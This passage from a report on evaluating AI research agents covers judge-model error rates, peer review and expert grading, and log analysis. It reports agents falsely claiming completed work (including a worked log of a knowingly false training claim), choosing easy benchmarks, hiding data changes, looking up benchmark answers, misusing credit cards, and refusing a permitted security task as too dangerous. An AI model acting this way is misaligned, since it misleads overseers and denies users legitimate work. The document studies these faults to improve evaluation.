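Opus was more consistent than Astra on single items but much less consistent on whole submissions. A submission must pass every item, so changing the verdict on one item changes the overall result only if the submission passes all the others. Opus's verdicts apparently changed more often in those cases, while Astra's changed more often on submissions that were failing other items anyway.

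Lee and colleagues chose Astra as their judge because its verdicts on whole submissions were more reproducible. But Astra also had the best results as an agent, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second on the integrity check. Given the FrontierPhysics comparison, a Claude judge should regrade all the submissions before anyone relies on the gap between the OpenAI agents and Opus 5.5.

### How small errors add up

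If all four gradings of an item agree about 90% of the time, and the disagreements are spread evenly over the items, a single grading differs from the usual verdict about 3% of the time. A rubric that requires every item to pass magnifies this small inconsistency.

If a grader wrongly fails 2% of the conditions that a submission meets, and these errors are independent, a perfect submission that must meet six conditions will fail about 11% of the time, as calculated earlier. If it must meet 50 conditions, it will fail about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98^50).

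Repeated grading helps a lot. Lee and colleagues grade each submission four times, and an item passes only if at least three gradings pass it, so two failing votes are enough to fail it. The probability of two or more wrong failures in four votes is

1 − 0.98^4 − 4 × 0.02 × 0.98^3 = 0.0023.

The faultless submission now passes all 50 items with probability (1 − 0.0023)^50, or about 0.89.

Letting tied items pass would raise this to more than 0.99, but the judge would miss more real faults. If a single grading misses a given fault 20% of the time, the fault gets through 2.7% of the time when ties fail and 18% when ties pass. Failing ties makes sense when passing a fabricated result is worse than failing an honest one.

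Another solution is to accept submissions that pass at least 90% of the items. Lee and colleagues report the result under this threshold alongside the strict result. With 50 items, random grading errors would then almost never fail a faultless submission. But a submission with five real faults could also pass, even if one of those faults was an invented experiment.

All of this assumes the judge makes its mistakes at random. In a FrontierPhysics task on modelling batteries, the judge penalized all three of Astra's runs for leaving out measured curves that the instructions had forbidden the agent to download. Four more gradings would probably have repeated the mistake. If half of the 2% error rate comes from items the judge always gets wrong, four votes raise the faultless submission's chance of passing to only 0.59, not 0.89. Votes from different judge models may help, but only if the models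 misjudge different items. Otherwise someone has to find the cause and rewrite the item or the judge's instructions.

### Correcting a pass rate

An evaluator who knows how often her judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the overall pass rate. *Sensitivity* is the share of good submissions that the judge passes (the same as recall), and *specificity* is the share of bad submissions that it fails. The observed pass rate is made up of good submissions that rightly pass and bad ones that wrongly pass:

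observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. If it passes 30% of an agent's runs, the corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85, or 29%, so the errors nearly cancel. If it passes only 8%, the corrected rate is 3.5%, because more than half of the passes are probably mistakes. Specificity therefore matters far more than sensitivity for very hard benchmarks.

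In the audit of Astra's runs, for example, the graders had passed 25 of the 34 runs that should have passed, a sensitivity of 0.74. The audit reported no wrong passes, so the specificity is 1. With these values, the formula gives 20.2%, the same as the audit's own corrected rate. This match is expected because the error rates come from the same runs, but Astra's pass rate after the repairs to the faulty tasks was also close, at 19.6%.

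The formula fails if the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the denominator is then zero and the verdicts contain no information. If the sum is only slightly above 1, small errors in either estimate cause large changes in the result.

The correction also fails if the error rates come from a different kind of submission. In PaperBench, the agent that ran o3-mini scored 2.6%. If the judge's 83% accuracy meant that its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.83, and the score were the share of items passed, the corrected score would be (0.026 + 0.83 − 1)/0.66, or an impossible −22%. The judge must have wrongly passed far fewer than 17% of the items in these weak submissions. One likely reason is that submissions without a script automatically get zero on execution and result items, so the judge can't make mistakes on them.

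For the same reason, a judge's error rates on one agent may not hold for another, especially if the judge favours models from its own family. To compare agents fairly, an evaluator would need experts to grade a random sample of each agent's submissions, including some that the judge passed, without seeing the judge's verdicts. If hardly any submissions are good enough to pass, as in *Into the Unknown*, the evaluator can't estimate the judge's sensitivity from such a sample and would have to add work that experts already know to be sound.

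## Expert assessment of research with no known answer

Checking a judge model requires experts who can tell good work from bad. When nobody has answered the research question before, the experts have no reference answer and must judge the work on its merits. To get such judgements, evaluators have submitted agents' papers to reviewers who didn't know an agent wrote them, asked people who had just worked on the same question to grade them, or had an expert write down in advance what an acceptable paper must contain.

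### Blind peer review

An evaluator can submit an agent's paper to the peer review that journals and conferences already use. The best-known case is the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that thinks of an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that the team submitted three of the system's papers, without human changes, to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops are smaller events held alongside a conference, usually with lower standards. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as planned, because an AI system had written it. The paper described an unsuccessful attempt to improve how neural networks generalize, which suited a workshop on interesting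 negative results. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that the workshop rejected the other two.

Zochi, a system from the company Intology, apparently did better. Intology reports that ACL 2025, a major conference on language processing, accepted one of Zochi's papers for the main proceedings. It is unclear how much people contributed. Kirgis and colleagues write in one place that people only helped prepare the manuscript, and in another that people also took part in the internal review and the reply to the reviewers. A good reply can determine whether a borderline paper is accepted.

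Acceptances are hard to interpret without the number of rejections. Kirgis and colleagues point out that agents write papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would produce at least one acceptance 88% of the time. The AI Scientist team reported all three of its results, but one acceptance in three submissions is compatible with a long-run acceptance rate from about 1% to 91%.

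Any single decision also depends heavily on luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers independently. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

These two figures are consistent if each committee accepted about 25 papers in every 100. They would then disagree on 25, so each would accept 12 or 13 papers that the other rejected, which is half of its acceptances. Committees that chose 25 papers at random would disagree on an average of 37.5. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625) = 0.33, which is better than chance but far from full agreement. An acceptance is still somewhat informative, because a paper accepted by one committee has a 50% chance of being accepted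 by the other, compared with 25% for papers overall.

Reviewers may also lack the time or knowledge to find serious faults. NeurIPS asks them to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line, and many review papers outside their speciality. In *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems*, Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues (2026) asked Kosmos, an autonomous research system, to find out from public data why some patients with inflammatory diseases don't respond to treatment. After about eight hours it produced a polished and seemingly convincing report that could easily have misled a non-specialist. The researchers inspected it closely and found that Kosmos had missed two highly relevant datasets and treated two nearly identical ones as independent.

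### Authors grade an answer to their own question

Kirgis and colleagues tried to get better-informed judgements with a method they call *shadow evaluation*. They give an agent the main question of a strong paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

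The expert assessment used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. In the first, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere studied whether a language model's personality could be measured and controlled as a set of separate traits by adjusting the model's internal weights. The second, by a group including researchers at the University of Toronto, concerned models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. These models may lose accuracy unnoticed when new data differ from the old. The agent had to use something specific to this kind of model to design an alarm that would detect harmful changes and ignore harmless ones.

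Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had six days, $3,000 of model credits, additional credits for graphics processors, and full web access. It could check its remaining time and money at any time and send drafts to several AI reviewers. The team wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. It stepped in three times: to fix a bug in the harness, to extend the five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable version of the papers.

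The authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

In the personality study, the agent picked five traits by hand, such as "formal" and "cheerful". It trained the model on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. David Africa, the lead reviewer, called this measure weak and potentially circular, because training on such words would raise the count whether or not the model's personality had changed more deeply.

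In the TabPFN study, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, objected that a few failures can't support such a general claim. He added that in his experience these signals do fail, so the agent's individual results were probably right. The alarm the agent recommended instead was very close to published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

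These faults would have been hard for a verifier to find. The code ran, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their experiments in the final papers. Nine of the twelve collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in endless errors, but the agents did all the engineering without help, including repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Both reviewers were also impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own.

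### Five recurring failures

From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identify five reasons why good engineering and reasonable first ideas led to poor papers:

- The agents misjudged what makes research publishable. They tested ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
- They didn't respond creatively to setbacks. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human ones, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
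- They didn't start again when an approach failed. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one in the days that remained.
- They managed their time and money badly. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their model credits.
- They lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

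The design may have contributed to the third failure. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, so writing up a negative result was an obvious way to meet the requirement. A human researcher with several days left would probably have tried another approach first.

The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, which suggests that current models are better at recognizing weak research than at fixing it. But there were only two papers and both were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

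To test whether the harness was at fault, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness. This agent had the opposite budgeting problem. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing. It made better use of real data than the earlier agent, but again ran experiments that were too small and reported a negative result. The published author scores cover only the two Opus papers, so the claim that Sol failed in much the same way depends on the team's reading of Sol's work.

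### How much to trust the rejections

The reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa commented that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he would leave this out of a real review. The agent had never seen that paper, and a different approach might have been just as valuable. Africa seems to have given credit for differences, since he scored the agent's paper 3 out of 4 for originality.

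The team declares its biases too. Some core members are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence, and a finding that agents can't do research supports this view. One core member, Stephan Rabanser, also co-wrote the TabPFN paper and reviewed the agents' work. The team's essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, proposes adding people with opposing views to the core team in future. Some collaborators already disagree with the core team about why the agents failed. They attribute the failures to the agents fixing on an early idea rather than to a lack of creativity.

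These biases probably didn't decide the outcome, because the main faults, such as a circular measure or a general claim based on a few failed attempts, are faults whether or not the reviewer likes the approach. The team has released the reviews so that others can check them.

How far the result generalizes is less certain. The team chose both questions, and six days is much less time than the original authors had. More time might not have helped agents that left much of their budget unspent, but a better harness might have. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personality run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research. They plan to study more papers with newer models, but no results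 seem to have appeared yet.

*Real Science Is Harder Than Benchmarks* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a related evaluation in the natural sciences, in which specialists compared agents' papers with published studies. The specialists had not written those studies, according to Kirgis and colleagues, so they had less reason to favour the original approach. However, agents may be able to find a published study online. Gulluoglu and colleagues, who share an author with that project, summarize what appears to be the same work. They report that none of the five systems matched the scope or depth of the original papers, and that repeated runs of one system gave different results.

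In their own three case studies, Gulluoglu and colleagues found that autonomous systems mostly failed where people with AI assistance produced usable work. The exception was predicting drug-related properties of molecules from small datasets, where one system matched the human expert. The human results were not always strong either. With a dataset the researchers had prepared, their models scored about 0.61 to 0.63, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, at predicting which patients would respond to treatment, and Kosmos scored 0.51.

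### Writing the conditions first

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues have experts decide what matters before seeing the agent's work, rather than afterward as in a shadow evaluation. Ten scientists, nearly all with links to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. Each follow-up had to be unpublished, doable on a computer and, if done well, worth publishing. About half are exploratory, such as finding out where a method fails, so the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question.

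One problem starts from a 2019 paper on automated X-ray experiments, in which a program chooses where to measure next. A researcher could follow it up in many ways, such as by trying the program on another instrument, analysing its mathematics or making it faster. The scientist chose to look for a strategy that reconstructs test functions faster than two existing ones. This choice rules out most of the possible papers but leaves the design of the new strategy open.

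The success conditions narrow the choice further. An early draft required an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions. After the scientist's edits, the strongest result requires a clear improvement on at least four of the five, with the new strategy matching the final error of both older ones using no more than half of the measurements. A grader can check this without knowing the best strategy. She no longer has to decide whether the paper is good science in general, only whether it meets the scientist's conditions.

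The scientists described each direction in two or three sentences and listed their criteria. Claude Opus 5 then expanded these into detailed instructions and rubrics, which the scientists edited line by line. They made 112 edits, about seven per problem. That is few for such long documents, so some conditions may reflect the model's standards for a good paper more than the scientist's. Unlike in PaperBench, the agents receive all the conditions in their instructions, so a hidden requirement can't explain a failure.

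The rubric items fall into three groups:

- *Integrity* means that the work contains no fabrication or unverifiable claims. For example, the numbers in the paper must match the logs.
- *Completeness* means that the submission contains everything the instructions require, such as the code, training records and a dated plan written before the tests.
- *Sufficiency* means that the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

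The grader calculates the share of items the submission passed in each group. Strict grading requires 100%, and lenient grading requires at least 90%. A submission is *valid* only if it passes all three groups under strict grading.

Suppose a task has 20 integrity items, 10 completeness items and 20 sufficiency items, and a submission fails one item in each group. Its pass rates are 95%, 90% and 95%, so it meets all three conditions under the 90% rule but none under strict grading. The two rules give the same result for any group with fewer than ten items, because a single failure takes the pass rate below 90%.

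### No valid papers, but clear differences between agents

Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions. There was no time limit, and the evaluators restarted any agent that stopped before judging its own work complete, up to five times. GPT-6 Astra graded the results (the previous section discusses its accuracy). The first two columns below give the percentage of items passed. "Direction items" are the completeness and sufficiency items combined. The other columns give the number of papers, out of 15, that met each condition.

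| Agent | Integrity items (%) | Direction items (%) | Integrity, strict | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8 | 83.6 | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7 | 74.9 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5 | 71.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5 | 66.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
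| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3 | 60.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4 | 52.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7 | 51.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 44.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 135 papers was valid. Only one, by Astra, was strictly complete, and none was strictly sufficient. Under the lenient rule, at most eight of the 135 could meet all three conditions, with four by Astra, three by Opus 5.5 and one by Sol. These are upper bounds because Lee and colleagues report the conditions separately, and the number of an agent's papers that meet all three can't exceed the number that meet the hardest one.

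The nine agents differ in their item scores, although they would all look equally bad at this work from the strict results alone. Astra passed 84% of the direction items and GLM-5.3 passed 44%, while Opus 5.5 did much better than Opus 5 on both rubrics.

Lee and colleagues describe the 114 papers with integrity problems as dishonest, which is too strong for some of them. The most common fault was a mismatch between the paper and the code, which an agent can cause just by forgetting to update a paragraph. False claims of completed work are harder to excuse, and they occurred in 68 papers. The agents again differed greatly, with such claims in 11 of Opus 5's 15 papers, two of Opus 5.5's and one of Astra's.

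Among papers by the same agent, running time had almost no relation to the share of items passed. Harder problems may take longer, though, so this doesn't prove that extra time is useless.

Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 submissions and found some of the same behaviour as Kirgis and colleagues. In 34 of them, the agent noticed that it had not met a requirement but reported the shortfall or accepted a worse solution instead of fixing it. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol made substantial attempts to improve a model it was developing of the forces between atoms. It acknowledged that the model still missed its main target and did worse than the existing method on three other materials, then wrote the paper. The two studies used different fields, harnesses and graders, so failure to start again is probably a real weakness of these agents and not a result of one team's test setup.

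### Choosing between the three methods

The methods differ most in whose judgement they use and when the experts give it.

| | Blind review | Shadow evaluation | Conditions fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risk of bias | Developers choose which papers to submit and which results to report | Graders know an agent wrote the paper and have their own solution | Conditions may favour an expected method; a judge model applies them |
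| Cost | Low for the developer, but it uses volunteers' time | $3,000 in model credits per run, plus computing and days of expert review | Expert time at the start, then about 28 minutes of automated grading per paper |
| Sample so far | Three papers from the AI Scientist, one from Zochi | Two questions, with author scores for two papers | 15 problems and 135 papers |
| Repeatability | Low, because another committee may decide differently | The same question works only until the original paper is public | High, because new agents can face the same conditions |
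| Room for unexpected methods | Wide | Wide, if the grader is open to them | Limited by the chosen direction and required procedures |

A blind reviewer has no reason to treat an agent's paper differently from a person's, which neither of the other methods can guarantee. Blind review is the right test for a developer who wants to know whether an agent's work can pass as ordinary research, provided she registers every submission in advance and reports every decision. It is a poor way to compare two agents, because luck would hide all but large differences unless each agent submitted many papers, which would be unfair to the reviewers.

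Shadow evaluations are better for finding out why a paper is weak. Nguyen could recognize that the agent's alarm was similar to two earlier methods, and Africa could see which experiments were missing. But each question is useful only for a short time. The personality paper is now public, so a new agent with web access could find it. A later agent would need a new question, and might score higher only because that question was easier. Evaluators could reduce this problem by running old and new agents on each new question.

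Fixed conditions are the best of the three for comparing agents. Parts of Lee and colleagues' text still describe an earlier round of 105 submissions from seven agents, in which only Sol passed the integrity check on any paper. Astra and Opus 5.5 later attempted the same 15 problems under the same conditions. This advantage may fade because the benchmark allows web access and its creators have published the agents' papers and logs, so future agents could read the earlier attempts. Someone may also publish one of the follow-ups.

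The conditions that make the assessments consistent may also exclude good work. Of the 135 papers, 120 failed at least one requirement about methods or procedures. Many of these failures were probably real errors, but as with other rubrics, some papers may have failed because they used a better method than the one required. An agent might also fail for showing that the scientist's direction was misguided, even though that could be the most useful result.

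Negative results show how expert assessment differs from checking against fixed conditions. The AI Scientist's negative result suited a workshop that wanted such papers. Nguyen could accept that the agent's signals didn't work and still reject its conclusion that no signal could work. Fixed conditions can accommodate a negative result only if the scientist has thought to allow for one, as in the problems about where a method breaks down.

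One remedy is to have the scientists read some of the papers without the rubric, as Lee and colleagues did when they checked their judge. If a scientist admires a paper that fails the rubric, the conditions probably need revising. The evaluators should then apply the revised conditions to every agent's papers, including those they have already graded.

### Is requiring every condition too strict?

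A result of 0 out of 135 is meaningful only if good human papers would do better, but the main results include no human papers for comparison. The closest evidence comes from FrontierPhysics, where a few of the task authors' own manuscripts failed a necessary condition, and papers by other people might fail more often.

The three groups of conditions also differ in how they compare with ordinary publication. Any honest paper should satisfy most of the integrity items, but reviewers seldom check a paper against its logs, and some published papers would surely fail if they did. Strict integrity checks are therefore tougher than those human authors face, but they are reasonable for agents that often claim to have done work they haven't.

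The completeness requirement goes well beyond normal practice because it calls for records that many journals and conferences would not require, such as dated plans and the training logs of every repeated run. It accounts for many of the failures, since 128 of the 135 submissions had missing or inadequate files or records. These files make the work easier to check, but a paper can be publishable without them.

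Sufficiency is closer to what a reviewer would judge, but it too sets a high standard, because an item passes only if it receives the highest possible rating. The instructions for one materials problem describe a minimum result, which the new method must achieve on at least one additional metal, and a "substantial" result, which requires large gains on all three. A journal might well publish a result between the two. The rubric for the same problem also covers whether the paper reads like a journal article and has clearly labelled figures, but few authors would expect a rejection for one unlabelled axis.

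Strict grading is therefore almost certainly harder to pass than human peer review, so the zero doesn't show that no agent wrote a publishable paper. The less strict figures still suggest that such papers were rare. Even the best agent met 90% of the sufficiency items on only four of 15 problems, and 83 of the 135 papers missed scientific targets the scientists had set.

Evaluators could measure the remaining gap by grading human follow-ups under the same conditions. For a fair comparison, the human authors would need the full instructions before they began, because they cannot be expected to keep a dated plan unless asked. This would be expensive for 15 problems, but even three or four human papers would show whether the conditions are demanding or practically impossible to meet in full.

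## Evidence from logs and records of work

Kirgis and colleagues had their agents' logs as well as the papers the agents wrote, so they could explain why the papers were weak. A log can show what an agent tried and abandoned, which errors it ran into, and whether it had noted that a claim in its paper was false. Companies that use agents in their own research can also draw on records of tasks that someone actually needed done.

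### One failed run with three faults

Suppose an agent attempts the project on duplicate documents. The evaluator planted 4,000 exact copies, but the agent removes 9,200 documents, so the verifier fails the run. In its paper, the agent concludes that removing duplicates makes a language model worse. A much shortened log might look like this:

| Step | Action or visible reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
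| 1 | Treats documents as duplicates if their first 100 characters match | Removes 9,200 documents |
| 2 | Notes that many different news articles open with the same line, but keeps the rule | – |
| 3 | Trains a model on the original text | Completes all 10,000 steps |
| 4 | Trains a model on the cleaned text | The disk fills up and training stops at step 2,000 |
| 5 | Notes that the second model is only partly trained, but compares the two anyway | Loss of 1.60 (original) and 1.71 (cleaned) |
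| 6 | Writes in the paper that both models trained for 10,000 steps | – |

The matching rule was a mistaken idea, the full disk was a tool failure, and the sentence about 10,000 steps was a false report. The verifier's score of zero doesn't distinguish between these problems, and a reader of the paper wouldn't notice any of them.

If the task came with too small a disk, the evaluator should fix that and repeat the run, but if the agent filled the disk with files it didn't need, the fault is the agent's. A larger disk wouldn't have saved this run, because the agent had already removed the wrong documents. The false report counts against the agent regardless of why the disk filled up. The agent's note at step 5 shows that it knew the second model was unfinished. Without that note, the evaluator couldn't rule out that the agent had overlooked the error.

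### Preserving and reading the record

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) defines log analysis as the systematic study of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs. An evaluator therefore has to keep the instructions and harness settings, every action and tool output, and the final files. The agent's own messages are not enough, because they may leave out important things that happened during the run.

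Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) report in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". This revealed to the model that it was in a test, and researchers discovered the problem only later.

Most of this team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They recommend deciding on the purpose of the analysis, organizing the logs in a searchable database, and then reading some of them before automating anything. Random logs are a start, but some kinds are especially likely to reveal a problem:

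- successes in suspiciously few steps, which may involve a shortcut;
- runs that ended close to a time or token limit;
- tasks on which repeated runs got very different scores;
- runs by an agent that solved hard tasks and failed easy ones.

Evaluators can discover kinds of failure by reading logs that look odd, but they need a random sample of logs to estimate how often those failures occur.

The institute's worked example uses Cybench, a set of 40 computer security challenges. The agent attempted each one ten times, and its scores were lower than expected. In several failed runs, it declined an important step as too dangerous or gave up halfway. The scores therefore partly measured the model's willingness to do the task, and treating them as a measure of skill alone would underestimate what the model could do.

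Dubois and colleagues also removed incomplete runs before their analysis. Removing a run makes sense if the machine crashed for reasons unrelated to the agent, but it hides a failure if the agent caused the crash. Evaluators should therefore report how many runs they dropped and why.

### Categories and agreement between coders

After reading some logs, the evaluator defines the categories of behaviour she wants to count. "Why did the agent fail?" is too vague for two people to answer in the same way. Dubois and colleagues would replace it with a narrower question, such as whether a tool was missing, and a visible sign, such as the error "command not found". A run might count as a false report if the paper says the agent did something that the log shows it didn't do. Whether the agent knew the claim was false belongs in a separate category because it requires different evidence. One run can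 fall into several categories, as in the duplicates example, and an "other" category covers unexpected behaviour.

Two people then code the same sample without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they look for false reports in 50 failed runs. Both flag the same 8 runs, neither flags 36, and each flags 3 that the other doesn't. They agree on 44 of 50 runs, or 88%, but because each coder flags 11 runs, they would agree on about 66% by chance. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66) = 0.65. Of the 14 runs that at least one coder flags, they disagree on 6. They should discuss those runs, rewrite the rule and measure agreement again on new logs, since they have already settled their differences over the old ones.

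### Extending the coding with a model

People can rarely read every log. The simplest automatic method is keyword search, which works well for standard error messages but badly for behaviour that agents can describe in many ways. In the Cybench example, a search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others. A language model can apply the coders' written rule instead.

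The evaluator then has to audit the model, including the runs it didn't flag, because checking only flagged runs can't reveal the cases it missed. Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 runs for false reports. Reviewers check 50 of these and confirm 40, then check 100 of the other 900 and find 3 that the model missed. The estimated total is 100 × 0.80 + 900 × 0.03 = 107 false reports, of which the model missed 27, or about a quarter. With only 3 misses in the sample, the number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 77.

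Large companies face this problem on a much larger scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic's system for reviewing its agents' past activity flags roughly 100,000 logs a week for further automated checks, and a person sees about 50 of them. Reviewing those 50 can show whether the most serious alarms are justified, but not what the system misses.

Some codes are numbers, which need a different check. METR (2026) had a model read logs of its staff's programming work and estimate how long each job would have taken without AI. The model's estimates typically differed from 34 human estimates by a factor of two to three, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. Correlation doesn't detect consistent over- or underestimation, so a model whose estimates were always three times the true value would still correlate perfectly with the truth. METR also warns that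 34 estimates are few, and that 26 of them came from people judging their own work, who may have misjudged it too.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web navigation, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000, less than $2 each, and produced 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. One person reading at a normal speed would need about 60 working years to get through them, although some of the text is probably repeated from one call to the next.

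Kapoor and Stroebl used a language model to help inspect the logs. It found agents that searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets, instead of solving the task, and agents that misused credit cards when booking flights. A score based only on the final answer could count a looked-up solution as a success, and checking that a booking exists wouldn't necessarily reveal that the agent had charged the wrong card. The models date from 2025, so how often this happened matters less now than how easily the scores could hide it. Kapoor and Stroebl share all the logs, so other researchers can look for behaviour that they missed.

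### Testing AI scientists for four research faults

If evaluators know what to look for, they can design tasks that make a fault visible. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, did this for the AI Scientist-v2 and a similar system, Agent Laboratory. They tested for four "pitfalls", a better word than misconduct, since a system can fall into them without any intention to deceive:

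- choosing easy benchmarks;
- letting test data leak into training;
- reporting only the more flattering measure of success;
- running several experiments and picking one because of its test result.

All the tests used an invented problem, so that the systems could not have seen the answers in training. A hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. For example, it might accept only sequences with exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape. The system has to develop a program that learns the rule from examples.

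In the test of benchmark choice, each system had to pick 4 of 20 datasets. It was not told how difficult they were, but it was given the best previous score on each, which was higher for the easier ones. When The AI Scientist-v2 was given these scores, 47% of its choices were from the easiest fifth of the datasets, compared with 18% when the scores were hidden. Agent Laboratory showed no such preference. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it picked the first four datasets on the list, although their order was random.

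To detect leakage, Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. With 30% reversed, a program that applies the rule perfectly should score only about 70%, so a score well above that limit suggests that something is wrong. Neither Agent Laboratory nor the AI Scientist-v2 trained on the test data, but the AI Scientist-v2 exceeded the limit in 5 of 20 runs, with three scores of 100%. In those runs it had used only part of the data or made its own, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory also made its own data in one run, but its score of 66% was below the limit, so only the logs and code revealed the problem.

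Each system could choose between two equally valid measures, and noise in the test data made results look worse on one of them. Neither system consistently chose the more favourable measure. When the instructions listed a particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was less favourable. The AI Scientist-v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used others instead.

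The clearest problem was selection after the fact. The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory both try several versions of an experiment and score them internally to decide which to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five versions, ranked from best to worst on every result, and reversed the order of only the test results. The AI Scientist-v2 never picked the version with the worst training and validation results before the change, but picked it in 49% of trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

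Preferring a method that works on new data is reasonable in itself, but some test results are lucky. If ten methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is tested independently on 500 examples, the best score will be about 73% on average. A paper that reports only the best-scoring method will exaggerate its accuracy, and readers can't tell because they don't see the other nine results.

### Finding the faults with and without the logs

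Luo and colleagues then had a judge model look for each fault in 200 projects, half of which contained it. The judge saw either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code. Its accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Fault | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of easy benchmarks | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Data leakage | 45.5 | 80.0 |
| Misleading measure | 49.0 | 73.5 |
| Selection by test result | 53.5 | 70.0 |
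| Overall | 51.4 | 74.0 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the paper alone was almost useless. F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.75 with the additional material.

The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. Leakage and misleading measures were rare or absent in the systems' real output, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand. For leakage, they describe changing the code and the logs but don't mention changing the paper. If the paper stayed the same, nobody could have detected the leakage from the paper alone. The two faults that occurred more naturally show smaller gains, of 15.0 and 16.5 percentage points, compared with 34.5 and 24.5 for the other two. The comparison also adds logs and code at the same time, so it doesn't separate their effects.

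Even with everything available, the judge found only 78% of the faults and wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, the judge would flag about 8 faulty projects and 27 sound ones in every 100, so more than three quarters of its flags would be wrong. The judge was a small model from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with AI-generated papers. That seems sensible, but at these error rates a person should check flagged work before rejecting it.

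### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

Most of the studies above used logs from tasks that an evaluator chose. Records of a company's daily work cover tasks that matter to users, including the vague requests and old code that benchmarks leave out.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models perform. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. In the duplicates project, the upper levels might look like this:

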